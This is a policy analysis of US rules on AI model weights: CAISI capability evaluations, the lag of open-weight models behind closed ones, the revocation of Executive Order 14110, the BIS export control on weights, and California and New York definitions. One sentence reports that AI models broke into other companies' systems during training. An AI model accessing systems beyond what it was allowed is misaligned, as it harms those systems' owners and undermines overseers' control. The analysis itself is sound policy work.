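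CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 came closest to measuring NTIA's runway. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI treated models like students and benchmark tasks like exam questions. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fitted both to the results using the formula:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

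On CAISI's scale, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

The same evaluation shows that a reason NTIA gave for not examining in depth the risk of AI escaping human control is out of date. NTIA wrote that AI agents "lack capabilities to independently perform complex or open-ended tasks". On PortBench, which asks an agent to rewrite a working software tool in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, open-weight models such as Kimi K3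 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's commercial success. Xinhua reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems during training.

Open models were further behind in hacking. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top US models, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. This was close to the pre-release testing that NTIA had wanted, but CAISI could not have stopped a Chinese company from publishing, even after a poor result.

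It is unclear whether any agency ever set up NTIA's full monitoring programme. CAISI does part of it by testing models and estimating the lag, but its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation does not set a score or lag at which the government should act.

### How long is the runway?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on 3 December 2026 by taking an open model's score on a common index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best US one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has moved up and down over the years:

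| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These figures depend heavily on which tests are used. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, which included private tests that developers could not have prepared for. In October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that 60% of it used private or withheld material, and the gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. Raschka's figures may also understate the lag, because companies can reach a score with an internal model months before releasing anything.

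Even so, three to eight months is a short time for a government to act. Section 4.6 allowed 270 days, about nine months, for the consultation and report alone. Restricting only US developers would not give the government more time. On Raschka's figures, if every US open-weight model disappeared, the best remaining one would still be only 93 days behind.

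## What ended in January 2025, and which definitions are used now?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancels 78 actions of the Biden administration and lists the AI order 59th. The opening section gives reasons for the whole list, chiefly diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, but none that concern AI.

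Trump gave a reason specific to AI three days later, in Order 14179. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described certain existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" and made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy. By December 2025 he was blunter. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers to "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". (It also credits the revocation to Order 14179, which is a slip, since 14179 itself calls the Biden order already revoked.)

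The word "paralyze" is hard to apply to the order's provisions on weights. BIS had expected its reporting rule to affect at most 15 companies, and the order put no limit on publishing weights. Trump may have had other parts of the long order in mind.

### The effects, item by item

The definition of "model weight" lost its force at once because section 3(u) had defined the term only "for purposes of this order". The order's definition of AI is still in use because section 3(b) took it from a statute, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which Order 14179 also cites for its definition. Congress had not defined "model weight" in that statute, so no statutory definition of the term remained when the order ended.

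Section 4.2 had required the Secretary of Commerce to make developers submit reports. That requirement also ended on 20 January, and no other order replaced it. The power to collect the reports came from the Defense Production Act, which a President cannot revoke because it is an act of Congress. A later administration could therefore send developers a similar survey without reviving the order, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering power in force.

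The revocation had little effect on the January 2024 survey because companies' answers had been due long before. Order 14148 did not require the government to return or publish what they had sent, and the Act's confidentiality rule still protected it.

It is unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security ever formally withdrew its proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have added the quarterly reports to existing regulations on industrial surveys, which do not depend on the order. The uncertainty has no practical effect on companies because the proposed rule never bound them.

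NTIA had already done what section 4.6 required, and its report contained findings and advice, so there was nothing in it to repeal. But the order that had prompted the report's monitoring programme was no longer in force, so any agency that wanted to carry out the programme would have needed another reason to do so.

### Why other rules survived

An executive order can direct how officials use their powers, but it can't repeal the statutes that grant those powers. A regulation that an agency properly issued under a statute also stays in force until the agency repeals it, usually through the same kind of formal process that created it.

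Order 14179 followed this division. Section 5 required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify anything that conflicted with the new policy. The agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, where the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules permitted in the meantime.

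Two other cases show how narrow a revocation can be. The Biden order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Trump told the Speaker of the House that this emergency "remains in effect" in a letter dated 17 March 2025, printed with the White House order. A second Biden order on AI, about building data centers, was not on the January list. It stayed in force until Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by Counsel Stack.

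### The export rule

Five days before the revocation, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much stronger rule on weights, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, not the Biden order. The rule limited exports of advanced chips and required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad.

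BIS said it chose weights because developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, or rivals can reconstruct them. Obtaining them either way may be much easier than training a new set of weights.

The control appeared as entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods and technology that may need an export license. It covered the "parameters" of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. A technical note defined parameters as "any value learned during training", such as weights and biases, and gave model weights as another name for parameters. The license requirement applied to every country, with an exception available in some cases. Officials reviewing an application would consider the destination, the model's performance and the security measures the recipient had agreed to, whereas under the Biden order, developers had only been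 asked to describe their security.

The technical notes also set out how to count operations. BIS wrote into the regulation the engineers' estimate of six operations per weight for each piece of training data, the same estimate used earlier for the order's reporting threshold. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

BIS also closed a loophole that let developers shift some of a model's training computation elsewhere by having another model write training text. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the weights of the model that generated the data were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model.

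Suppose a company trains a new model with 7 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text written by its older closed model. Generating the text took 10^24 operations, and training the older model took 4 × 10^25. The total is:

(7 + 0.1 + 4) × 10^25 = 1.11 × 10^26

The new model's weights therefore need a license. If the older model had been open-weight, the total would have been only 7.1 × 10^25, and the new model's weights would not need a license.

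Published weights were exempt. So were most models built on them, unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the training operations, whichever was higher. A second exemption covered any closed model trained with fewer operations than published methods would need to match the best open-weight model, so the limit rose as open models improved. If that limit reached 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could be exported without a license. This makes sense, because requiring a license could do little to stop a foreign rival from getting abilities it could already get by downloading an open model. But someone had to estimate the limit, and BIS left exporters to rely on official guidance or ask for a ruling.

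The rule was also stricter than the order toward cloud companies, which the order had not required to report on weights they stored for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* includes a warning for cloud companies that helped train a controlled model for a customer based outside a list of approved countries. These companies were to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights and, if so, apply for a license or tell the customer to get one.

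### A rule on the books but never enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The web version of the press release, dated 13 May, described the rescission as "announced", while the PDF, dated 12 May, described it as "initiated".

A press release does not remove a regulation from the Code of Federal Regulations. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to rule on what Commerce had done. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), accepted Commerce's account that the rescission was only planned and that the rule was still in the Code. But GAO found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which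 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that the instruction covered every company, was final, and had not been issued as a draft for comment.

The law firm Pillsbury noted that Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress, and concluded that exporters were still legally bound by a rule the government had promised not to enforce. The government can seek penalties for five years after an export violation, so a company that sent controlled weights abroad in 2025 was relying on that promise to last. The risk was probably small, since it would be awkward to prosecute a company for trusting an official announcement. Still, the case shows that a regulation is much harder to undo than an executive order, since one line in a list ended Order 14110 but the press release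 left 4E091 in place.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded the export rule on 19 November 2026 through a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It had filed the new rule three days earlier, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule focuses on chips and on remote access to them by companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS confirmed that it had never enforced the old rule, although the control on weights had been law for about 22 months.

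*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, published in an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), lists what the repeal removed, including entry 4E091, the warning to cloud companies, a provision covering some weights produced abroad, and a separate definition of "Model Weights" in the export regulations. Gayed calls the weights control "central-planning overreach" that drove allied governments toward foreign suppliers. That complaint fits the rule's limits on chips better than its control on weights, because those suppliers sell hardware.

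### Wordings that remain in federal documents

The order's definition still appears in technical guidance. NIST's 2024 guide to secure software development for generative AI, Special Publication 800-218A, has a glossary entry for "model weight" that comes from the order. Revoking the order did not withdraw the guide, so engineers who follow it can still use the definition. The guide is voluntary and does not require anyone to report or protect anything.

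GAO's decision describes model weights differently, as numerical parameters that "weight the results of certain operations more or less heavily than others", a phrase from the introduction to the export rule. Taken literally, this excludes a bias term, such as the 0.1 in the worked example at the start, because a bias is added to a result and doesn't weight it. But the export rule's technical note expressly includes biases, and it should prevail over the introduction, which is only explanatory. GAO's use of the phrase doesn't change what counts as a weight, because GAO was deciding a question of procedure.

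The June 2026 order on advanced AI did not restore the reporting duty, since its framework for early access to models is voluntary. Later in 2026, Trump changed the terminology through Order 14434, under which BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". An agency that wanted to reuse section 3(u) today would presumably have to define a model weight as a number within an "SI model".

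### The definitions compared

States have meanwhile written their own definitions. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how inputs become outputs. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used nearly the same definition but applied it to any AI model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

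The table applies each wording to two of the harder cases from the discussion of section 3(u).

| Text | What counts as a weight | Regression coefficient in a bank's lending software | Chatbot temperature chosen by a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (revoked) | A numerical parameter within an AI model that helps determine its outputs | Very probably | Probably not |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | Numerical parameters in the layers of a neural network | No | No |
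| Export rule, 2025 (rescinded) | Any value learned during training | Fits the definition, but the model is far too small for 4E091 | No |
| California's SB 53 | A numerical parameter in a frontier model, adjusted through training, that helps turn inputs into outputs | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | As in California, but in any AI model | Probably | No |

The export rule and the state texts exclude a temperature set by a person more clearly than the order did, because they require model weights to come from training. The same requirement excludes the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

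Temperature is still hard to classify when engineers fit it to data after the main training, so that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. That value is learned, but whether it is learned "during training" depends on whether the fitting counts as training. This matters little for security, because a thief gains almost nothing from a single temperature.

The training requirement raises a more serious question about altered copies. A developer can average the weights of two versions of a model, or round a model's weights to compress it, and training did not directly produce the resulting numbers. A strict reader could argue that they were never "learned" or "adjusted through training". A court should reject that reading, because the values still come from training and a thief could otherwise escape the definition by spending a few minutes averaging or rounding stolen weights.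 The order didn't have this problem, because its definition did not depend on where a number came from.

"Learned" describes the coefficients of a simple regression better than "adjusted", which suggests repeated small changes. Software can calculate these coefficients directly from the data, without starting from a guess and correcting it. But fitting a model to data is commonly called training, and New York's original wording probably covered it. Whether it did would have had no practical effect, because the act's duties concerned only frontier models.

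California's restriction to frontier models has more consequences. If a developer used a frontier model to train a smaller one that kept most of its abilities but took only 10^25 operations to train, the numbers in the smaller model would not be "model weights" under SB 53, even if they would be useful to a thief. The order would have counted them as model weights, although the smaller model would also have fallen below its interim reporting threshold unless it was trained mainly on biological data. The export rule's method of counting operations would have brought the smaller model under the rule if the developer relied heavily on unpublished text from the larger model and the larger model was closed. New York's original text counted a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained to imitate it, as a frontier model itself if the computing cost more than $5 million.

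### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and uses the term in two duties. The first requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights against unauthorized changes or transfer by outsiders or their own staff. This security requirement does not cover weights the developer has released, and neither did the voluntary commitments of July 2023.

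SB 53 lets developers choose their own security measures rather than setting a standard, but a developer that fails to follow the measures it has published can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is stronger than the order, which only required a company with poor security to report it, but weaker than the export rule, under which officials could refuse a license if the recipient's security was inadequate. Publication also revives the concern about a "target list" for hackers, which SB 53 addresses by letting developers remove details that would endanger security or reveal trade secrets.

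The second duty applies to all frontier developers. They must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this clause until someone had been hurt, and the copy might have been in use for months by then.

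New York's original text was broader here. It covered theft, accidental release and unauthorized access that showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if no harm had yet occurred, and it gave developers 72 hours to report. This design is better for weights, because a stolen copy can't be recalled and a report is mainly useful as an early warning. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

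Trump's December 2025 order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order could not repeal those laws, just as the January 2025 revocation could not repeal the Defense Production Act. Only a court, Congress or California could remove California's definition.
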